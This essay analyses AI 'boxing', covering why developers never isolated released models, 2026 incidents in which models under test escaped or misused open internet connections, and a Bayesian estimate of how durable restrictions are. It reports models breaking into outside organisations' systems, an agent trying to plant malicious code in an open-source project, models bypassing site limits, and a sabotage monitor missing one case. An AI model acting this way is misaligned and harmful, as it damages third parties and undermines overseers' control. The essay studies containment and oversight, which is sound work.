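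Critics' silence is much weaker evidence about private practice. A company might have held back a browsing tool for six months because its safety staff objected, and never told anyone. A smaller developer, or one whose documents few English-speaking critics read, might have kept a model isolated without anyone noticing. Governments may run isolated systems in secret. But one undisclosed delay would not amount to a rule, and an obscure exception would not show that the industry as a whole had adopted boxing and then abandoned it.

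On the public record, developers did not isolate their released models. The evidence is fairly strong for OpenAI, because people closely examined its early connections to the web at the time, and weaker for developers that received less scrutiny.

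## Isolation during testing, which developers did adopt

Developers did not isolate the models they released, but they tested many models in closed environments. The claim that nobody adopted isolation is therefore true only of deployment. Isolation during testing is also closer than isolation in deployment to what Chalmers and Babcock et al. had recommended. In 2026 test isolation failed publicly at two AI companies, which then had to choose between repairing it and giving it up.

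### What a closed test environment is for

Companies test models before release to find out what they can do. Cybersecurity evaluations are among the riskiest of these tests. In a common kind, called capture-the-flag, testers give the model a fictional scenario, hide secret information (the "flag") on another machine, and tell the model to break in and fetch it. They often switch off the safeguards that the public version will have, to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

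Such tests also reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and testers run them many thousands of times. Repetition makes rare behaviour likely to appear. If a model does something dangerous once in ten thousand attempts on average, testers who run ten thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of seeing it.

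Developers give up much less by isolating a test than by isolating a product. A test environment needs only what the task requires, such as a target machine, some software and a link to the model. Customers don't depend on the model under test to book flights or look up today's news, and the developer can still sell a connected version afterwards. Isolation takes engineers' time and may delay a release, but it does not make the product less useful.

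The main drawback of isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. A human attacker has internet access, so a model that testers keep offline may look less dangerous than it is. Some abilities, such as researching a question on the web, are hard to test offline, and OpenAI gave WebGPT live web access even during training. Safety testers, who most want to know how dangerous a model is, therefore have a good reason to connect it to the internet.

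### The incidents of 2026

According to Anthropic's account of 30 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models then entered the production systems that run Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have obtained internet access. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. These incidents involved six runs and three models.

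All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a testing partner of Anthropic. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed this on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account.

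Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Isolation may have failed in more runs than that, because a model could have had an open connection without using it to break into anything.

The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across another set of tests with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from a January 2026 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside cybersecurity testing. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. All four came from the same partner's evaluations, and in each a misconfiguration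 had left the internet connected.

This search is much broader than the first, but a model did the reading and could have made mistakes. Anthropic also tested a different set of monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the known incidents. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's surroundings as simulated.

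By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation too. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

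The third case came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off.

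AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

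AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems but not from the public internet. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI said that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It added that such settings had been common in evaluations of the most advanced models. Test isolation before July 2026 was therefore real but had large gaps, some of them intentional.

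### How the testers responded

On 31 August Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of each environment. It had paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before resuming, it added software that monitors each test as it runs. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments.

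It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and said it was following them itself. By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's own API, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.

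Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need internet access despite this default, and says it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays outside its task.

OpenAI first tightened its monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), its new tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment for training and evaluation, including offline environments, and noted that these settings differ from those in which customers use its released models.

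AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and promised three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI still allows internet access, but staff now have to justify it in cyber tests, where it used to be standard.

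Anthropic went further in October, after finding more problems on the live web. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. OpenAI's researchers had feared something similar in 2021, when they stopped WebGPT from filling in forms. Some of the cases Anthropic found involved the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic considered them much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said that the ones it had identified had minimal real-world effect.

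Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This covers more than the August rule, which applied only to cyber evaluations. But it was temporary from the start, and 24matins' *Anthropic : des agents IA contournent des protections et sèment le trouble* (2026) describes it as a suspension while the company strengthens its monitoring and safeguards. It is unclear whether the suspension was still in force in early December 2026.

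Anthropic plans to restore web access once the new safeguards are ready, and the August default for cyber tests can continue whether or not it does. Restoring access without the promised safeguards would be a retreat, so an outsider would need to know what Anthropic had improved to judge the change.

### Adopted, breached and kept

Whether a restriction was adopted, whether it worked and whether people later dropped it are separate matters, and the three organisations differ on them.

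| Organisation | Had it isolated the tests in question from the internet? | Did the isolation hold? | What did it do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Strengthened containment, including offline environments for training and evaluation |
| Anthropic | It meant to, but a mistake left the connection open | No | Made "no internet" the default for cyber tests, then suspended live web access in internal evaluations |
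| AISI | No, it allowed access deliberately | There was none to fail; the sandbox protecting its own systems held | Began to require a justification for internet access |

The best evidence of adoption comes from Anthropic, which said in July that most of its cyber evaluations run in environments with no internet connection. Since 31 August, isolation has also been its written default. There is less public evidence of OpenAI's earlier practice, but the company had isolated the environment that its models left in July, and it has since described a broader policy. AISI restricted internet access in its cyber tests only after the incident, though it says it was already using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

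The isolation plainly did not hold, but OpenAI and Anthropic both intended to keep these models off the internet, and neither decided to stop doing so. Their incidents are evidence about how well companies build and check a barrier, but little evidence about whether companies are willing to have one.

Someone who mainly wants protection from dangerous models may find this distinction too generous. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January, and the company did not discover the problem until July. For about six months it believed those tests were offline, and a rule that a company mistakenly believes it is following protects nobody. But the remedy is better checking, such as verifying the connection before each test and letting outsiders inspect the records. Anthropic has adopted the first measure and agreed to a version of the second, by giving METR wide access to transcripts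 and staff for an independent investigation.

After the failures, none of the three organisations announced that it was giving up on isolation, though they could have argued that sealed environments had proved unreliable and that their time was better spent training models to behave well. Anthropic did put more effort into training, but it also strengthened the isolation. This is some evidence against the idea that people abandon a restriction once they see it fail, since in this case the failures gave the testers a reason to extend it.

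### How much a few months can show

We can learn little about durability from a few months of stricter testing. Only about four and a half months separate OpenAI's disclosure from early December 2026. If companies dropped half of all restrictions of this kind within a year, at a steady rate, a given restriction would still have a 77% chance of lasting that long. If they dropped only a fifth, the chance would be 92%. A fragile restriction and a fairly sturdy one would both probably have survived this long, so the survival of this one barely helps us tell which it is.

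Developers also found it unusually easy to be strict during these months, because journalists were reporting the incidents, outside investigators were reading the transcripts, and any company that relaxed its rules would have looked careless. A better test of their strictness will come when attention has faded and a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

The longer record of test isolation is slight evidence that developers will keep a restriction in place. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, and if it kept most of them offline from the start, the practice had lasted nearly a year and a half before the July disclosures. But the company describes what it does in most of these evaluations without saying how long it has done so. A restriction that is so little trouble may also last simply because nobody has much reason to remove it.

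The repairs delayed Anthropic's tests and some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were taking steps such as slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but adds that "neither is stopping". The companies accepted short delays to make testing safer, so commercial pressure does not always override safety, but it is not yet known whether they would accept a long delay.

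If test isolation weakens, it will probably happen through exceptions. AISI had a legitimate reason to leave the internet on, which was to make tests realistic, so nobody there had to argue that isolation was pointless. The practice continued as the models became more capable. Anthropic's August rules allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, and AISI's new approach depends on how strictly staff judge each justification. Either organisation could keep its written rule but grant so many exceptions that most tests were connected again. The share of high-risk tests run offline each year would therefore be a useful measure of whether isolation is lasting, but neither organisation has committed to publishing it.

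Outside enforcement could make isolation during testing more durable, but there is little of it so far. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. Australia's government has published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. Such guidance can make carelessness harder to excuse, but a company under pressure can disregard it more easily than a law.

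A second objection is that released products stayed online throughout. This is true, and it limits what we can learn about boxing from the tightening, because a company that takes its test models offline has not shown that it is willing to do the same with the products it sells. Anthropic says its August practices do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic treats testing and deployment differently because released models have safeguards that testers switch off. When it checked those safeguards against the three incidents it had reported in July, it found that Fable 5's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three. A separate safeguard, which blocks dangerous autonomous actions in some of its products, would have blocked two. If those results carry over to ordinary use, isolation matters more in testing than in deployment, and a developer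 could require it only in testing without being inconsistent. However, the results come from the company's own checks on three known cases, and the safeguards have to work against attempts that nobody has seen before.

Still, test isolation is a counterexample to the strongest form of the argument from boxing, that the competitive pressure that led companies to connect their products to the internet will defeat every other restriction too. The same companies, under the same competition, kept models off the internet during testing, when doing so interfered little with their business, and tightened the practice when it failed. It is therefore risky to assume that companies will reject a restriction that places little burden on them because they rejected a much more burdensome one.

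## Why developers did not box their models

Developers were willing to isolate tests but not products. There are five plausible explanations:

- Isolation would have made the models too useless to sell.
- Nobody demanded it, because safety researchers had argued that boxing would fail.
- The proposals concerned human-level or superhuman AI, and the first connected models were far weaker.
- The proposals imagined one machine in a laboratory, but developers built a service for millions of people.
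- Developers relied on other safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use them.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but which one mattered most affects what we should expect of other restrictions. If the main obstacle was the burden on developers, a rule that burdens them little should do well, but if it was that nobody asked them to box their models, even that rule may not be adopted.

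### The cost of isolation

*GPT-4 Plugs In* opens by describing GPT-4 before OpenAI connected it. The model knew nothing about events after September 2021 and could do nothing outside its chat window. Mowshowitz thought these limits would "often destroy most or all of the value proposition" for everyday purposes, and he often used the rival products Perplexity and Bard instead.

Customers seem to have wanted models connected to outside tools. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. On launch day, Willison wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that the feature made ChatGPT "much more interesting as a general purpose tool".

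This is good evidence that a connection adds value, but it doesn't show that an offline model can't be sold. ChatGPT had no web access for its first four months, and the people asking for plugins were already using it. A more defensible claim is that an isolated model loses customers to a connected rival. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of the debate about machine superintelligence, anticipated this by warning that corporations might loosen or remove controls on AI to gain an advantage over competitors. A full box would also hurt sales much more than keeping a chatbot offline, since the public couldn't use the model at all.

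OpenAI did accept some loss of usefulness when it launched plugins. It ran code that the model wrote in a closed environment with no internet access. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company admitted that this limited what the code could do, but called it "the right initial tradeoff". It also restricted the plugin browser to requests that fetch a page. OpenAI therefore gave up some features for safety despite commercial pressure, but it still connected the model to the internet, and by calling the tradeoff "initial" it left itself free to change its mind.

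If developers rejected boxing mainly because it would have made their products less valuable, they should resist other restrictions roughly in proportion to how much value those remove. Their acceptance of isolation during testing fits this pattern.

### The missing demand

Lone Pine, a LessWrong user commenting on Mowshowitz's post of late March 2023, found it strange to complain about the lack of boxing "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen'". Lone Pine agreed with Yudkowsky that a box would not hold a dangerous AI, but wrote that "we cannot know" whether OpenAI would have been more reluctant to connect GPT if safety advocates had pushed hard for boxing anyway, or whether the new Bing and the plugins would have been delayed by a year or two, or indefinitely.

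Readers who replied to *GPT-4 Plugs In* were mostly sympathetic, but they disagreed about how much a campaign would have achieved. The reader whose sandbox plan had been discouraged added that, some months later, the same safety advocates thought it reasonable "compared to what humanity is actually doing". Another called the lack of a campaign the AI alignment community's largest failure so far, saying that a workable method already existed in "simboxing", which means developing an AI inside a simulated world. But this reader also expected that OpenAI and other companies would have resisted, because they wanted the most capable models they could get. A third blamed Yudkowsky's habit of treating any security process with a visible flaw as worthless, when an imperfect one might have slowed things down or given some warning.

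In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reports a general consensus among researchers that confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain". He is quoting his own earlier paper on confinement, and the quoted passage cites only one researcher, Chalmers, on the impossibility of a perfectly leakproof system. The reported consensus is a specialist's impression of his field rather than the result of a survey. It also concerns a harder problem than GPT-4 posed, because Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work.

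He also reproduces the mathematical argument from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Someone could write a program that carries out an arbitrary computation and harms people only if that computation finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether this program is harmful could also decide whether the computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every computation. As Yampolskiy notes, the result covers arbitrary programs. It rules out an algorithm that judges every program correctly, but a developer doesn't need one to keep a particular model off the network.

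The scepticism lasted until at least 2024, when *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a review of the field, reported that confinement is "not considered an ideal long-term solution". But a precaution that will eventually fail can still be worth taking in the meantime. In an online discussion after WebGPT, one participant said that people broadly agreed a box could not hold an AI for long as its capabilities grew, but disagreed about whether to use one anyway to gain a few months or years.

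Sam Altman proposed something close to boxing in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a blog post he wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed. He called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that "beyond a certain checkpoint" they could require developers to work only on airgapped computers. Because of the AI-box experiments, he doubted that such safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, but he wrote that the idea "at least feels worth trying". He thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for reading drafts.

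So some people did say it, and the future heads of two leading developers knew the idea years before their companies connected any models. But Altman was listing examples of what a law might require during development, not asking companies to isolate the products they sold, and his suggestion does not seem to have led to a campaign. A weaker version of Lone Pine's explanation still holds. People had proposed isolation and some had warned against connecting models, but no organised group was pressing developers to box them.

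If this explanation is right, the boxing case tells us little about restrictions that have organised support. Safety researchers may also weaken a partial measure by criticising it too thoroughly. In October 2026, scientists supplied some of the missing demand by asking for hacking-capable models to be offline by default.

### Nondecisions

People may also fail to demand something because they expect to lose. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed this idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), where they criticised colleagues who measured power by who got their way in open decisions. They argued that a group can also use power by upholding values and procedures that keep an awkward issue from coming up.

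A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this practice "nondecision-making". They distinguished it from deciding not to act, because the issue never comes up for a decision. Their example is Springdale, a small American town that two other researchers had studied. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. They kept quiet, and their grievances never came to a vote. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that an observer cannot see a nondecision, but said that an observer can look for the unspoken grievance and for whatever keeps people from voicing it.

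The idea fits Lone Pine's account badly. In that account, safety researchers thought boxing would fail, so they were not suppressing a demand they wanted to make. Yudkowsky, who did the most to persuade them, had nothing to gain from the sale of connected models.

It fits the cost explanation better, because developers had something to gain. OpenAI also described releasing plugins gradually as a way to study their safety in real use, consistent with its "iterative deployment philosophy". To people who accept that philosophy, anyone who proposes isolation seems to be obstructing safety research. OpenAI may have believed this sincerely. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for that possibility, noting that a dominant group may be unaware of its dominance because nobody has seriously challenged it.

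Even so, a company that considers isolation and rejects it as too costly has made an ordinary decision. OpenAI publicly weighed the risks of web access, for WebGPT and again for the plugins. To show a nondecision, we would need to find people who wanted isolation but said nothing because they expected the companies to block it. The reply predicting that companies would resist comes close, but its writer wasn't explaining why anyone had kept quiet.

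*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, says their approach "does not aid empirical analysis". The boxing case shows the difficulty. People who stay silent because they feel powerless look much like people who are unconvinced.

Bachrach and Baratz expected that once a suppressed issue becomes public, those who benefit from the existing order will openly oppose the people raising it. The scientists' letter has made isolation a public issue. Developers might openly oppose it whether its absence was a nondecision or simply a matter of cost, so their opposition would do little to show which explanation is right. If several companies readily agreed to isolation, that would count against both explanations and suggest that the companies had mainly been waiting for someone to ask.

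### The unmet condition

A developer could accept everything in the boxing literature and still connect a weak model to the outside world, just as villagers who plan to evacuate when a river reaches five metres can stay at home at two metres without abandoning the plan.

Much of that literature did make boxing conditional on an AI's capability. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* discusses boxing as a way to control agents "more intelligent than their makers", and repeats Vinge's example of an AI that thinks millions of times faster than its captors and gives them helpful advice that incidentally sets it free. Altman's airgap rule would have applied only after development reached a certain checkpoint. WebGPT's developers thought their model was far below the level of capability at which escape becomes a concern.

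The condition was not universal, however. Babcock and colleagues wrote their 2017 guidelines for sandboxing "intelligent programs of all levels", though they had testing in mind. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the AI industry had no equivalent of the village's gauge. Altman gave no measure for his checkpoint, and nobody had the job of announcing that a model had passed it, so a developer could keep saying that the time for boxing had not yet come.

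If developers did not box their models because the models were not yet dangerous enough, we can learn nothing from this about restrictions that apply immediately. We would also expect developers to have started isolating their models once they became dangerous enough, and we can now check whether they did.

### A service instead of a machine

The older proposals would have kept an AI on sealed hardware or in a simulated world, with a few trained people watching. Developers instead sold access to models over the internet, and no company could supervise a popular product in the way the proposals described. If a million people each talked with a chatbot for ten minutes a day, following their conversations would take about 167,000 hours a day, or nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

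There was also no single moment when someone let the AI out. Programmers already had the API, so Mowshowitz at first thought that plugins added nothing users could not build themselves. He corrected himself after learning that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise when to call a plugin, which its customers could not do. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* he also expected plugins to bring in people who cannot program, encourage others to build more connections, and get everyone into bad habits. Withholding plugins would therefore still have been worthwhile, even though selling a service had already made isolation partial.

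This explanation also depends on the cost explanation, because developers chose to sell a service partly for the money. Its additional point is that the proposals gave little practical guidance for the product developers built. A rule about a gatekeeper and a text terminal does not settle whether a chatbot may use a search engine. We should therefore expect more from restrictions on things a developer directly controls, such as which tools a model can use or who may open an account. Some of these are easier to enforce on a central service, because every request passes through the developer's computers.

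### Other safeguards

Before it launched plugins, OpenAI had testers look for ways to abuse them. According to passages quoted in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, the testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI responded by limiting what plugins could do and releasing them to a small group of users first, rather than withholding them.

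Mowshowitz suspected that the testers had been "checking for the wrong kind of problem". Refusal training and filters mainly stop people from misusing a model, while a box mainly stops the model from doing harm by itself. A model that refuses to write a scam email may still break into a stranger's server while pursuing a task it treats as harmless, as Claude did in tests. Monitoring can address both dangers, but only if someone notices the problem in time, so these safeguards only partly replace a box.

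The best evidence that developers treat safeguards as a replacement for boxing is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, once it thought its safeguards were good enough, it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions about sensitive biology.

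Such safeguards do not improve steadily with each model. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions Anthropic adds in its own chat product improved the results.

If this explanation is right, developers will turn down a restriction when they believe a less burdensome measure protects against the same danger, and they should be more willing to accept one when they have no substitute.

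### Capable models, still connected

The weakness of early models cannot explain why developers connect current ones. In tests in 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations, which was far beyond WebGPT's abilities. Yet TechSpot reports that Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 through its API, cloud platforms and a desktop app. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the more restricted Mythos 5.1 goes only to vetted partners, but this limits who can use the model rather than what it can connect to.

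These models may still not be the superintelligence that Bostrom wrote about, and in that sense the condition remains unmet. But the reason for leaving weak models unboxed was that they could do little damage if connected, and that reason no longer holds. The unmet condition is still a good explanation of what developers did between 2021 and 2023. If it is also read as a forecast that they would isolate their products once the danger became real, it has been wrong so far.

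Anthropic did restrict Mythos because of a dangerous capability, but not by boxing it. It limited access and then added safeguards, and both measures left it with a product to sell. This revives the cost explanation in a modified form, in which developers avoid a permanent loss of usefulness when they have a safeguard that preserves the product. It does not show that developers refuse every large cost, since Anthropic gave up most of its potential Mythos sales for a time.

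Developers would probably also lose more by isolating their models now than they would have in the past. Fable 5.1 is aimed at customers who want help with assignments larger than a single request, and Anthropic has cut prices in a way that should make long-running agents cheaper to run. Isolation takes away much more of the value of an agent that works for hours on a customer's files and accounts than it would have taken from a chatbot in 2022. A restriction that begins only when models become very capable may therefore require developers to give up the most, because it takes effect when the product is most valuable.

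We cannot tell from the 2026 record whether developers decided against boxing because of its cost or because they relied on other safeguards, since either reason would lead us to expect connected products and isolated tests. We could learn more from a case in which a released model's safeguards had clearly failed and only isolation would prevent further harm. If the developer kept that model connected, cost would be the better explanation.

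Some of the reasons developers did not box their models, namely cost, lack of demand and an unmet condition, do not apply to a restriction that is cheap, that people are demanding and whose triggering condition has been met. Developers could still reject such a restriction if it does not suit the product or if they think they have already dealt with the danger.

| Why developers did not box their models | What this implies for a restriction that is cheap, demanded and already triggered |
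|---|---|
| Isolation made models much less useful | Developers have little commercial reason to refuse it |
| Nobody demanded isolation | It has the outside pressure that boxing lacked |
| The models were too weak for the proposals to apply | Developers cannot justify waiting for more capable models |
| The technology differed from the one imagined | Its chances depend on whether it fits the products that developers actually sell |
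| Developers relied on other safeguards | Developers may still refuse it if they think an existing safeguard covers the same danger |

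## How far one non-adoption should move an estimate

Learning that developers never boxed their released models may reasonably make someone more pessimistic about other restrictions on AI. The size of the change depends on the stage at which boxing failed and on how surprising that failure would be if restrictions usually succeeded. A rough calculation suggests lowering an estimate of their durability by only a few percentage points.

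### Five stages

A restriction must get through five stages to succeed completely, and it can fail at any of them. Somebody has to propose it, a developer or government has to adopt it, the people it binds have to obey it, it has to have the effect its makers wanted, and it has to still be in force years later.

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000), by the law professor Kal Raustiala, distinguishes compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule changes behaviour in the desired way. For most of their history, international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so the quotas had little effect on whaling even though compliance was nearly perfect on the official figures. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After the Soviet economy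 collapsed, the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their output had fallen. Raustiala expected those economies to recover, so their compliance then was a poor guide to whether they would comply later.

The two kinds of isolation got to different stages:

| Stage | Isolation of released models | Isolation during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Yes | Yes |
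| Adoption | No known case | Yes, at some developers |
| Obedience | Nothing to observe | Mixed; mistakes left some tests connected |
| Effect | Nothing to observe | Mixed; some models reached outside systems |
| Still in force later | Nothing to observe | Too early to tell |

For released models, we have one observation, which is that developers did not adopt boxing. It can inform an estimate of durability only if whatever stopped them from adopting boxing would also make them drop a restriction they had adopted. Suppose a friend has never taken up running. If bad knees put him off, he would probably also give up a training plan that somebody talked him into. But if the idea never occurred to him, the fact that he doesn't run is almost no evidence about whether he would keep to the plan.

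One case can teach us about another only if they share a cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends historical comparison as a tool for policymakers, citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important data. It adds that AI companies need not have the same motives or follow the same path. With boxing, the most likely shared cause is commercial pressure, which could stop a company from adopting a restriction or lead it to weaken one it had already adopted.

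### Bayes' rule with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 1, which gives the first hypothesis a 75% probability.

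To apply the rule, we have to consider how well a rival explanation fits the evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, recommend it for evidence such as interviews and archives, because researchers often show that the evidence fits their own explanation without checking whether it fits another one better. They reviewed 56 relevant articles in two environmental politics journals and found some effort to assess rival explanations in only ten. None compared how likely the evidence was under each explanation.

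For boxing, suppose there is a 50% chance that the pressure against restrictions on AI is overwhelming (hypothesis H) and a 50% chance that it is moderate (hypothesis M). Suppose also that a restriction, once adopted, has a 30% chance of lasting under H and a 60% chance under M. The starting estimate of durability is the average, 45%. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

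The estimate is always a weighted average of 30% and 60%, so the non-adoption of boxing could lower it by at most 15 points, even if it made someone certain of H.

**In Case A, developers do not adopt the restriction, and many causes could explain this.** Non-adoption is very likely if pressure is overwhelming, say 0.95. But it is also likely if pressure is moderate, say 0.70, because developers may have thought their models too weak to need a box or faced no organised demand for one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. The probability of H rises from 50% to 58%, and the estimate of durability falls from 45% to about 43%.

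In **Case B**, a developer boxes its released models for some years, then stops soon after a rival offers connected ones. I assume this has a probability of 0.8 under H and 0.2 under M, since a developer that had already accepted the drawbacks of boxing would seldom give in so quickly to moderate pressure. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability of H rises to 80% and the durability estimate falls to 36%.

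**Case C: developers seriously consider the restriction and reject it only because of its cost.** They agree that it would make their models safer. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3, the ratio is about 3.2, the probability of H rises to 76%, and durability falls to about 37%.

Much of Case B's weight as evidence comes from its details. If we knew only that a restriction had ended, the probabilities would follow from the durability we have already assumed, 0.7 under H and 0.4 under M. A restriction may end because something better replaces it, or because the technology it covered disappears, so an unexplained ending is fairly weak evidence of overwhelming pressure.

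| What we observe | Probability under H | Probability under M | Likelihood ratio | H afterwards | Durability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: non-adoption, many possible causes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% | 43% |
| An adopted restriction ends, cause unknown | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 64% | 41% |
| Case C: rejection on cost alone | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Case B: adoption, then a quick retreat under pressure | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% | 36% |

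From what we know, boxing belongs in case A. As a rough guide to the strength of evidence, Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe a ratio between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 as "positive", and one between 20 and 150 as "strong". Case C only just counts as positive. Fairfield and Charman prefer to convert ratios into decibels, by analogy with sound. Case A comes to 1.3 decibels, and the smallest difference in sound that an adult with good hearing can notice is about 3 decibels.

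Fairfield and Charman discuss a similar case. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, five European oil companies wrote to governments asking for a price on carbon. Other researchers had argued that oil companies supported such policies because they expected to profit, since a carbon price hurts coal more than the natural gas that many of them were moving into. Fairfield and Charman replied that companies trying to head off harsher rules could have written much the same letter, and judged that it favoured the profit explanation by only about 4 decibels. The letter fits the profit explanation well, and non-adoption fits the explanation of overwhelming pressure well, but in both cases the rival explanation fits nearly as well.

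The probability of non-adoption under moderate pressure could be as low as 0.5, which would put durability at 40%, or as high as 0.9, which would put it at about 45%. The starting belief in H matters more. A pessimist who began with an 80% belief in H would have estimated durability at 36% before hearing about boxing and about 35% afterwards. That pessimism may be right, but boxing adds very little support for it.

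### Too costly to try

The best argument that boxing should count heavily rests on Case C. A restriction that every developer considered and refused to try may be better evidence of strong pressure than one that a developer tried and later dropped. The illustrative numbers are consistent with this, since rejection on cost alone has a ratio of 3.2, compared with 1.75 for an adopted restriction that ended for unknown reasons.

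Studying only adopted restrictions can also mislead. Where pressure is strongest, restrictions may never be tried, so they never appear on a list of broken promises. Research on treaties describes a similar problem. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that countries generally comply with their treaties, but argued that this is often because countries write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A good compliance record for such treaties is weak evidence of how a demanding one would fare.

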